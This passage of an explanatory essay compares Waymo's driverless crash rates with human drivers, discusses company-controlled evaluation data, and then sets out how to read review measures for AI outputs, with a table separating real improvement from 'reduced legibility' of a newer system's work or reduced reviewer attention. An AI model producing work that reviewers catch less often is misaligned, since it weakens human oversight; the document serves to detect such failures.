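Crash rates give better evidence because a serious crash usually comes to light even if nobody was supervising the car. Waymo publishes an analysis of its own crashes, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Regardless of who was at fault, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rate was 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the 0.21 for human drivers.

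To make the comparison fair, Waymo used human crash rates from the same cities, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious crashes.

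As in the hospitals, differences in reporting can distort the result. Until 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. Most human drivers would never report that, so comparing raw counts would have made the driverless cars look worse than they were.

Waymo collected the mileage data, chose the methods and has an obvious interest in the answer, but it links its results to the crash reports it must file with the federal government so that others can check them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a partly independent test. The institute read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads, 22% qualified. Over about 50 million driverless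 miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars but could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish its driverless miles.

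Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a tension between access and independence. The company that runs a system often has the most complete data on it and the most to gain from a favourable result. They do not think this invalidates the company's analysis, but they want the company to state what it counted, how much the system was used and under what conditions, and what comparison it made. The same details would make incident figures for AI agents easier to interpret, because ten incidents in a month mean little unless readers also know how many tasks the agents performed and how risky those tasks were.

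Waymo may well have been right in 2019 that its cars were improving. Later crash data fit that view, though they compare the cars with human drivers and do not track changes in the software. But severe crashes are rare, and Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in their rate. Waymo could collect that evidence only by putting driverless cars on public roads at scale, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

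### Reading the measures together

Each measure can fail in its own way, so a disagreement between two of them can help identify what went wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, but an audit implies that they catch only 30% of real ones. The planted errors are probably too easy to spot. If the audit instead implies a catch rate much higher than 60%, the auditor may also be missing real errors, or the planted ones may be unusually hard to spot.

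The table shows how to read a fall in the correction rate. It assumes that the tasks have stayed similar and that the company has searched for later failures equally hard, for the same length of time after each release. The audited error rate is confirmed corrections plus estimated missed errors, as a share of all outputs. "Old-style" refers to errors planted in work from the earlier system, and "new-style" to the same errors planted in work from the current one.

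| Correction rate | Planted-error catch rate | Audited error rate | Later failures | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Falls | Fall | Real improvement |
| Falls | Falls in new-style work, steady in old-style work | Steady or rises | Rise, perhaps after a delay | Reduced legibility |
| Falls | Falls in both styles, but recovers when reviewers expect errors | Steady or rises | Rise, perhaps after a delay | Reduced attention |
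| Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady or fall | The system has improved, but reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Fewer needless corrections, with no change in safety |
| Falls | Steady | Seems to fall, but auditors cannot judge many outputs | Too early to tell | No verdict |
| Falls | Not measured | Not measured | Fall | No verdict, since serious errors may be rare or slow to surface |
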